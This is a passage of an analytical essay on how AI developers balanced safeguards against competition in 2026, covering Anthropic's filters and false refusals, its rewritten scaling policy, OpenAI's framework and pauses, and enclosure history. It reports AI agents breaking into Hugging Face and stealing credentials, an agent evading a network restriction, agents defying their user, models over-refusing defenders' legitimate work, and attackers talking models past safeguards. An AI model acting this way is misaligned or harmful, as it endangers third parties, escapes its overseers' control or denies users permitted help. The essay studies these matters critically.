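Anthropic says it rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, consulted experts and produced new training data, and that the filter now better distinguishes innocent requests from dual-use ones. It also says the filter now allows many requests in the safety margin that it used to block. If a small share of those requests are harmful, allowing them adds a little risk. Anthropic checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no rate.

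To settle the matter, Anthropic would need to run both filters on the same set of harmful requests and publish the share each one missed, along with the share of innocent requests each one stopped. Setting both filters to stop the same share of innocent requests would also help. If the new one then caught more harmful requests, it would be the better filter. The difference between that setting and the one Anthropic chose would measure how much its tolerance for risk had changed. Skilled testers would also have to attack both filters, because a filter can do well on ordinary harmful requests but badly when someone rewrites them to get past it.

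Even with that data, it would be uncertain how much competition influenced the change. Anthropic had promised on launch day to narrow the filters, before any customer could leave over them. It also made the change after releasing Opus 5, which replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, so a wrongly flagged student now gets a better answer than she would have in June.

### The attack on Hugging Face

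Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken into its servers. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its models had done this during an evaluation. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a Hugging Face machine. The agents then stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

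To investigate a security incident, Hugging Face wanted AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to leading models through their developers' commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the AI analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

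The disclosure, Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) do not name the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the case shows a limit of falling back from Fable to Opus, an older model. Fable 5's filters examine everything the model reads, including attached files, so a log containing malicious code can trigger them even when the question is harmless. Opus has its own filters, which the same file may also trigger.

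The switch also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside its own systems. Models of Fable's class come with a requirement that Anthropic keep all traffic for 30 days, which a victim of data theft might dislike even if the models refused nothing. But Hugging Face had tried the commercial models first, so it switched because of the refusals.

Few customers could have switched to an open-weight model as easily as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting such models and which has the hardware and staff to run a large one at short notice. A hospital in the middle of a cyberattack usually doesn't have the hardware or the staff to do this.

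### Wider access or redesigned access

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its official disclosure was more moderate. In it, the company said that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

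Lukasz Olejnik, an independent consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, argued that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers can still get capable models. He expects the gap to widen as open-weight models improve. As with the engineer who switched to GLM 5.3, the strength of his argument depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of what attackers can already use.

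In July, CNA also quoted Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird. He agreed that the safeguards were "creating a competitive opening" for Chinese models, but thought American developers should redesign access instead of abandoning safety, by controlling who can use which capabilities rather than applying the same refusals to everyone. Developers have reason to hesitate before loosening their filters, because attackers in several recent breaches had persuaded models that the work was legitimate defense.

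Kothari's approach would answer Olejnik's objection if developers verified enough defenders in time. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack. Delangue would still object to any arrangement in which a developer chooses who counts as a defender. SANS, an organisation that trains security professionals, says that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is" and advises security teams to test an open-weight model before they need one.

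### The safety penalty

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for what defenders lose when a model refuses to help them. If a model won't explain a piece of malware, the analyst has to do the work by hand, and during an attack she can't get that time back. Attackers who use unrestricted models don't face this penalty. Bianco says the penalty used to be worth accepting because commercial models reasoned so much better. He believes open-weight models have since closed most of that gap, while the restrictions on commercial models have tightened.

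His argument implies a break-even point. Suppose a commercial model saves *C* hours on each task that it accepts but refuses a share *r* of tasks, and an open-weight model saves *W* hours and refuses none. A team that can use only one should choose the open-weight model if

*r* > 1 − *W*/*C*.

If the commercial model saves 10 hours and the open-weight model saves 8, the break-even refusal rate is 20%. Campbell and colleagues reported refusal rates of 12.2% overall and about 34% for malware analysis in models from 2024. At those rates, the team would save more time by using the commercial model for general work and the open-weight one for malware. If the open-weight model improved until it saved 9 hours, the break-even rate would fall to 10%, and the team would save more time by using it for everything.

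A team that can keep both models does better still. If the commercial model refuses 20% of tasks, the team saves an average of 9.6 hours per task by trying that model first and turning to the open-weight one after a refusal. The commercial developer then loses only the work it refused, which is a much smaller loss than the hospital's whole account. The more customers follow Bianco's advice to keep a second model ready, the less commercial reason a developer has to loosen its filters for them. But the delay after each refusal could still drive away teams that handle urgent attacks.

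Bianco also says Hugging Face's change of model delayed its response. In its disclosure, the company mentions no delay and stresses how fast the analysis was. The failed attempts must have taken some time, but nobody has published how much.

### Signs of customers leaving

There is little public data on how many customers switched models. CNA reports that GLM-5.2 rose quickly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, but gives no numbers. GLM-5.2 had come out only in June, cost less than its American rivals and was nearly as capable, so it would probably have gained users even if those rivals had never wrongly refused a request. Zhipu's shares had risen nearly ninefold since January, mostly before the attack on Hugging Face. Bianco urges security teams to record how often models refuse them. A survey that collected these records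 and asked what each team did after a refusal would be far better evidence of switching than a rise in the usage charts.

Anthropic's revenue growth in the first half of 2026 provides very little evidence about how customers responded to Fable 5's broader filters, so it doesn't refute the claim that caution loses the market. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the period, about 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. But Fable 5 was on sale for only about three days of that half-year, and the growth came almost entirely from models with narrower filters.

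The third quarter is a better test, because Fable 5 returned on the first day of the quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Together with the half-year figure, this implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, a rise of nearly 150%. So Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the first full quarter with Fable 5 on sale, though few companies grow by 45% in three months.

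Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic did badly compared with OpenAI in that quarter. He attributes this to customers' dislike of several Opus models, impressive competition from OpenAI's Astra, concern about Fable's data retention and possibly a seasonal dip. He does not mention refusals, but data retention is also a safeguard against misuse, one that most users never see. If he is right, Anthropic lost some business through caution. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raised data retention with corporate buyers soon after the launch, warning that it brought safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility".

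Prices could also explain part of the slowdown. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were becoming alarmed at their AI spending. Revenue totals can't be used to distinguish customers who cut their budgets from those who left because false refusals annoyed them.

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports a figure from the prospectus that seems closer to the question, a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. This means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, a total that already accounts for those who left. But growth among the remaining customers can offset many departures. If 10 of 100 equal customers left and the other 90 spent ten times as much, the rate would also be 900%, and the ten could all be security firms. The number of customers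 spending at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to more than 11,900, but this count is slow to reflect losses. It covers the twelve months to September, so it still includes a company that spent that much by June and left in July.

Anthropic has the data for a much better test. It introduced the new biology filter on its own services on 6 August, with the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. If biologists' use of Fable 5 rose more on Anthropic's services than on the cloud platforms in the days before those platforms got the filter, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much use false refusals had been preventing. For instance, if use rose by 20% on Anthropic's services and by 5% on the cloud platforms, the new filter would probably account for about 15 percentage points. The comparison would work best with existing customers who stayed on one platform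 throughout.

Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

### A claim that safeguards cause misbehaviour

In the complaints described so far, safeguards provide protection but make models less helpful to legitimate users. In a November post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) argues that safeguards against misuse can also make a model act against its own user. He calls this problem the misuse-misalignment trade-off.

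He bases this on one incident, in which AI agents defied his co-founder. The title alludes to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order. In his view, a model that can withstand long and ingenious attempts to get forbidden help has to avoid anything that resembles the forbidden subject. He thinks this avoidance extends to legitimate work on related subjects and can lead the model to take drastic steps against the person it is working for. He calls the result "trauma" and "paranoia", but his argument depends only on the more ordinary idea that training a model on one kind of request can change its behaviour on others.

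On this reading, he would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters. For biology, he would keep the filters but remove the training that makes the model refuse. He accepts that unskilled attackers would get more help but expects law-abiding companies to gain more. He says the decision needs experiments first.

He suggests that researchers could give a model a series of tasks that come gradually closer to cybersecurity and measure whether misbehaviour rises. They could also compare models with different combinations of training and filters. Finally, developers could estimate what fraction of recent serious cyberattacks involved their models. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together were involved in more than half, he would consider it an easy decision to remove the safeguards built into the models.

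The first two would be real tests, but the third would not, because it counts only the attacks that happened. If commercial models had a part in 60 of 100 serious attacks, but would have had a part in 120 of 160 without safeguards, their 60% share would pass his threshold even though removing the safeguards would add 60 attacks.

One incident is not enough evidence for so large a change. He does not compare the system with a version without safeguards, and agents can defy a user because of unclear instructions or an unrelated fault in training. But his question about filters is fair. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference holds only if the filters around a model don't change how it behaves, which his second experiment would test. If he is right, a developer could have a safety reason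 to loosen its safeguards, and outsiders would find it even harder to tell whether it did so because of competition.

### Who complains and who does not

How much people complain about a restriction is a poor guide to how many it affects. The hidden limits affected about 0.03% of Fable 5's traffic, far less than the fallbacks did, but they caused the greatest outcry. They affected AI researchers, who have large audiences and understood at once what Anthropic had done. A student whose question about cells went to an older model probably accepted the answer without complaint.

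People protected by a refusal seldom know about it, so they do not complain when a developer removes it. If Fable 5's filters stopped an extortionist from attacking a hospital in July, the hospital would have noticed nothing unusual. A company that analysed a break-in with a commercial model and met no refusal would also have been unlikely to make the news, so the Hugging Face case cannot show how often models refuse defenders' requests.

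Counting all the defenders who asked for help during an attack, and how many of them were refused, would correct for that. Deciding whether the filters were worth having would also require knowing how many attackers they stopped and how many of those moved to GLM-5.2. Developers can estimate the first number from their own records, but the second is much harder to estimate because an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer sends no records to anyone.

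## What developers promised and what they did under competition

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first public framework of its kind from a frontier developer. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic named capability levels, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and set protections for each. It said it would pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready.

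In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. The change mattered beyond Anthropic. By then, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The promise was more about delay than false refusals, and it covered only catastrophic risks. An attack on one hospital, for example, falls under Anthropic's ordinary usage rules. Version 2 only kept cyberattacks under assessment, and version 3.0 doesn't list them among its risk categories.

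### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its promises about chemical and biological weapons are in the first group. Anthropic says it will keep filters at least as robust as its original ones, along with access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security measures against theft of the model. Its recommendations for the industry include much stronger security, roughly enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model.

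Anthropic therefore kept its restrictions on what users can do with a released model and withdrew its unconditional promise to delay. Cost may explain much of this. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) writes that it put the existing protections in place at a reasonable cost, but that the stronger ones might be impossible for one company. It cites a judgement by the research institute RAND that the highest level of security is "currently not possible".

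An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct changes what Anthropic promises.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
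| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the situation studied in race models, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation, although that is where competition puts the most pressure on a developer.

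Even if all of Anthropic's competitors are careful, the evidence of this may be too weak to trigger its promise to match them. Suppose Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting convincing evidence about any one careful competitor, independently of the others. Its chance of getting convincing evidence about all of them is 64% with two competitors and only 33% with five. Competitors that want Anthropic to hold back therefore have to be careful and give it convincing evidence that they are.

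Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes to the policy that this requires doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. A model could be extremely useful to extortionists long before it reached that bar.

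### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. It writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.

According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

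Whether a pause would backfire depends on how much the developer's presence makes its rivals safer. Suppose a careful developer adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and each of its two rivals adds 5, for a total of 12. A pause removes the careful developer's 2 points, but its rivals may become more dangerous if they had been copying its safety research. If each rival's share rises to 6.5 points, the total becomes 13, more than before the pause. The pause lowers the total only if each rival's share rises by less than 1 point.

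If the careful developer added only half a point of its own, the break-even point would be a quarter of a point per rival. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that is much safer than its competitors, and any developer may believe that about itself. A lone pause also doesn't have to backfire. In Gan's race model, total risk fell when one company cut its research deeply, even though its rivals kept racing.

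Anthropic's argument also assumes that a company that stops building more powerful models loses most of its influence. But a company that paused could still study the models it already had. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. In their view, a published report calling the risk unacceptable would not get the same reaction if the company released the model anyway.

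Version 3.0 is weak evidence that competition has forced Anthropic to release something unsafe. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company removed the promise before it had to pause to keep it.

### Other reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic also blames the difficulty of measuring danger. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it is hard to persuade them with such unclear evidence. It adds that American politics has shifted towards economic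 growth and competitiveness.

The old promise could also distort the evidence. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or a pause. Removing those consequences could make the company's reports more honest, but it also removes much of the pressure to have protections ready in time.

One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with the higher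 one for highly capable models.

Anthropic gave up the obligation but still did at least some of the work, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. A sceptic could say that the company moved the threshold as its models approached it.

Anthropic had changed its rules at convenient times before. In May 2025, the month it activated stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons, it also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company said the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may well be right, but because the company writes both the rules and the exceptions, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is sound or merely convenient.

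### How firm the old promise was

Anthropic had always allowed itself exceptions to its restrictions, and Williams and Freund trace how these widened. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its protections if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

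Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker protections and promises to raise them if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are careful. The two policies could produce the same protections in many cases, but only the old one required caution when nobody knew what the rivals were doing.

Few people outside the company seem to have understood the promise as conditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who has followed the company closely, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Hubinger replies that he meant only that the policy stated the lines clearly, and that he had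 not promised they would never move. Habryka also set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force Anthropic to pause, and the estimated probability has fallen to about 0%.

### The critics' replies

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep its promise regardless of the consequences. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that a company should still be held accountable for breaking a promise. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but not because the old policy requires it.

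Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to break the promise in practice, but he objects that people had relied partly on its commitments when deciding whether to support the company or, in some cases, work there. In his account, many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and the company did not correct them before advancing it. He now treats its commitments as statements of intent. He also fears that "you should see one of the other guys" will become a nearly universal excuse for going ahead.

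Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, says he never believed in the policy. He asks others to notice how often his cynicism about such promises proves justified. One correct prediction is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises that are hard to keep, though it doesn't show that a company will break every promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, replies that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments well, and can end up tied to measures they regret. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules about specific technical measures, but it is less convincing against a general rule to stop when risks are unacceptable, because that rule leaves the company free to choose how to reduce them.

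Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but later became more favourable. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the way out, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had always doubted that the company would pause. They also like the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other developers' models, it must compare itself with those developers, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report.

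Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Williams and Freund suggest promises that would have been easy to keep whatever rivals did, such as having a minimum number of staff work on the published safety goals. Such promises would barely have slowed Anthropic down, so it is hard to blame competition for its failure to make them.

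Anthropic has since amended the policy several times. In April it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. This answers critics who thought Anthropic had ruled out a pause, but it creates no obligation. Anthropic also weakened an internal check. In version 3.0 it promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, while in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest.

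### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI has had a provision of this kind since April 2025. OpenAI writes in its public summary that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence when it appeared.

The full text is stricter than the sentence suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. OpenAI can then lower its safeguards only if it announces the change, the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer". It must also share information to support that last claim.

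The condition about overall risk is stricter than the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 50% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 95%. If attackers try both systems, with independent chances of success, they get help from at least one 52.5% of the time. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards until they stopped only 70%, it would still be more protective than its rival, but attackers would succeed 65% of the time. That is a large increase in risk, so the clause should forbid the change. If the rival's safeguards stopped nobody, loosening OpenAI's would add no risk in this example. Read strictly, the clause therefore allows substantial loosening only when a rival's system is almost unprotected, but OpenAI itself decides how to interpret it.

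The requirement to maintain stronger safeguards than the rival also makes it harder for developers to keep weakening theirs in response to each other. If two developers had the same clause, only the one with stronger safeguards could invoke it in response to the other. The minimum level of safeguards would still depend on the least careful company, as in Polborn's model, and a developer that released a powerful open-weight model could lower that minimum for everyone.

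Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When its internal safety advisers judge whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, they routinely consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and how well those companies safeguard them. For this step, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce a change or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could conclude that weaker safeguards were sufficient because similar help was available elsewhere, without using the clause that critics noticed.

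| Policy | Starting point | What a rival's conduct can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if protections are not ready | Allows looser restrictions if a reckless rival threatens imminent catastrophe | Extreme emergencies only |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause if protections are not ready | Allows weaker protections if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Must admit the overall risk and seek regulation |
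| Anthropic, 2026 | Keep existing protections | Requires stronger ones if all rivals are careful | Needs strong evidence about the rivals |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards sufficient for each level of capability | Allows weaker ones if a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Must stay above the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk |

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it.

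### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for models with "Critical" capability, its highest level, during development as well as at release. In 2025 the company had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun the rewrite as a model called Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold and still referred readers to the 2025 framework.

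By then OpenAI had slowed its own work. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in August the company paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The 1 September announcement dealt more directly with misuse. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave only a small group access to Astra's full cyber functions and made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

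On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within days said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

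| Decision | Trigger | Length | Before or after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause in training | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | After |
| Limits on Astra's cyber functions | Critical rating for cybersecurity | Open-ended | Before release, but after the attack on Hugging Face |
| September pause in training, testing and tool use | Agent evaded a network restriction | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | After |
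| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Poor results in internal tests | Planned October release abandoned | Before release, but after both incidents |

OpenAI has not published what these decisions cost in sales. Constantin writes that a related measure, OpenAI's new monitoring, adds about 20% to computing requirements. If this applied to all its computing, a fixed supply of chips would do about 83% as much work as before, equivalent to losing nearly nine weeks a year, far more than a two-week pause. The real loss is probably smaller, since OpenAI need not monitor all its computing so closely. Still, a permanent requirement can slow a developer more than a temporary pause, even if it attracts less attention.

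OpenAI paused while Anthropic and Google were selling competing models, which contradicts the claim that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone. Competition could still make such pauses shorter and less frequent. Nobody knows how long OpenAI would have paused without rivals, or whether it would have tested its agents more carefully before July.

Most of the restraint followed failures by OpenAI's own agents. When a developer's own agent attacks another company, the developer risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it bears more of the harm than it would if one of its users had attacked a hospital. Only the limits on Astra's cyber functions are clearly meant to protect outsiders by restricting what customers can do. These limits also preserve some revenue, because OpenAI can sell the functions to verified organisations.

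OpenAI continued both to show restraint and to release products after October. On 18 November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it was pacing releases, had paused internal training and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It acknowledged that its safety requirements slow releases. According to its *Safety* news page, it had announced GPT-6 Cyber, for cybersecurity agents, on 5 November and Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, on 9 November. Its access programme also covers GPT-6.2 Astra, so it still offered a later model in the series despite abandoning version 6.1.

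Anthropic's conduct does not closely match its written policy either, and that spring it was prepared to hold back more than the policy suggested. In April, two months after dropping its promise to pause, it limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing because of the model's cyber skills, a danger that version 3.0 of the policy had left out of its risk categories.

### Agreements between rivals

If each developer fears that the others will go ahead, they could agree to slow down together, but competition law makes this risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could look like one. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it faces much less legal risk than developers that privately settle how long each will wait or which customers each will refuse.

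Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that companies cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

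Courts and regulators generally treat shared technical standards more leniently than agreements about price or output, so developers have more freedom to agree on how to test a model than on when to sell it. The common scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google is closer to a technical standard. A law that required every developer to wait before selling a model would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement among themselves.

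Anthropic's conditional promises are another way to encourage restraint without a contract. The company says publicly what it will do if its competitors prove that they are careful, and each competitor can decide for itself whether to do so. But if every developer promised to be careful only once it had strong evidence that all the others were, they could all keep their promises while nobody was careful. Anthropic's unconditional protections against weapons reduce this problem for that risk, since competitors can match them now.

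Anthropic thinks that, ideally, outside bodies would decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether the justifications are good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their rules so that developers do not favour the most lenient ones. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real, but argue that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic does.

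### What statements reveal about motives

Reluctant and indifferent developers would both blame competition, so Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" is little evidence of which kind Anthropic is. The remark is also somewhat at odds with Mowshowitz's observation that Anthropic was arguably in the lead at the time.

A developer's conduct is stronger evidence that it takes the risks seriously when a developer that cared little would be unlikely to do the same. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from a 50% chance that a developer takes the risks seriously.

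| What the developer does | Chance if it takes the risks seriously | Chance if it cares little | Updated probability that it takes them seriously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames competition in public | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Pauses after its agents attack another company | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Withholds a finished model before any incident | 60% | 20% | 75% |

OpenAI's pauses in August and September resemble the middle row, because almost any company would have stopped to find out what had gone wrong. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence, but OpenAI was already under scrutiny, and another escape by one of its agents could have been disastrous for the business. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is closest to the last row, but a limited release to some of the world's largest companies can also be good business.

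Statements are more informative when they hurt the company that makes them. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of other developers' models. A developer that cared only about sales would avoid such an admission, since customers, investors and regulators would read it. Any developer would like to publish a report that finds the risks acceptable, so such a report is less informative.

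Now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, any future pause would be better evidence of its priorities. Under the old policy, the company might have paused to avoid the embarrassment of breaking its word. Now a pause would be voluntary in most situations. Mowshowitz has said that if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost, he will publicly admit that he was wrong about the company.

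## Historical cases in which elites gained at the population's expense

It will take years to work out who gained and who lost from the decisions AI developers made in 2026, but historians have had that time with older technologies. The enclosure of English farmland, the factories of early industrial Britain, and leaded petrol all seem to fit the claim that owners take the gains while the population bears the losses, though competition played a different part in each.

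### The enclosure of English villages

Villagers in much of England once farmed partly in common. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, as late as the 1790s, farmers owned strips of land scattered across three large open fields. In villages like this, people could graze animals on the fields after the harvest. They also shared meadows, marsh and rough pasture for keeping livestock, cutting turf for fuel, and digging clay and stone for building. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) studies what happened when landowners divided such places into compact private farms and abolished the common rights.

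The landowners of each parish, usually a village and its land, decided whether to enclose it. Enclosing a whole parish by private agreement required all of them to consent. From about 1750 Parliament would overrule objectors if the owners of roughly three quarters or four fifths of the land, measured by value, were in favour. If three families owned £8,000 of a parish's £10,000 worth of land and 60 smallholders owned the rest, the three families could enclose the parish even if all 60 objected. Villagers who used the commons but owned no land did not count towards this threshold.

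Commissioners then heard claims and drew the new map. A farmer could prove that he owned a strip more easily than a labourer could prove an old custom of cutting turf, and the commissioners did not compensate every right. Owners also had to pay for surveys, fences and roads. These costs averaged at least £12 an acre. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres owed £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, and the money was due at once. Farmers who could not borrow might have had to sell. At Barton, the three families behind the enclosure ended up with 63% of the parish.

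Landowners applied to Parliament where they expected to gain most, and many other parishes had already enclosed some land privately, so simply comparing parishes enclosed through Parliament with the rest would be misleading. A committee, typically made up of local members of Parliament, checked each bill against a long list of formal rules, so whether a bill passed depended partly on chance. For each parish, Heldring and his co-authors calculated how often petitions from surrounding parishes had succeeded, and used this rate to separate the effect of enclosure from the reasons for wanting it.

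One study finds that by about 1830 enclosure had raised wheat yields by 45%. It also finds that enclosure had raised inequality in landholding by 0.22 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 when all holdings are equal to 1 when one owner has everything. The average parish scored 0.74.

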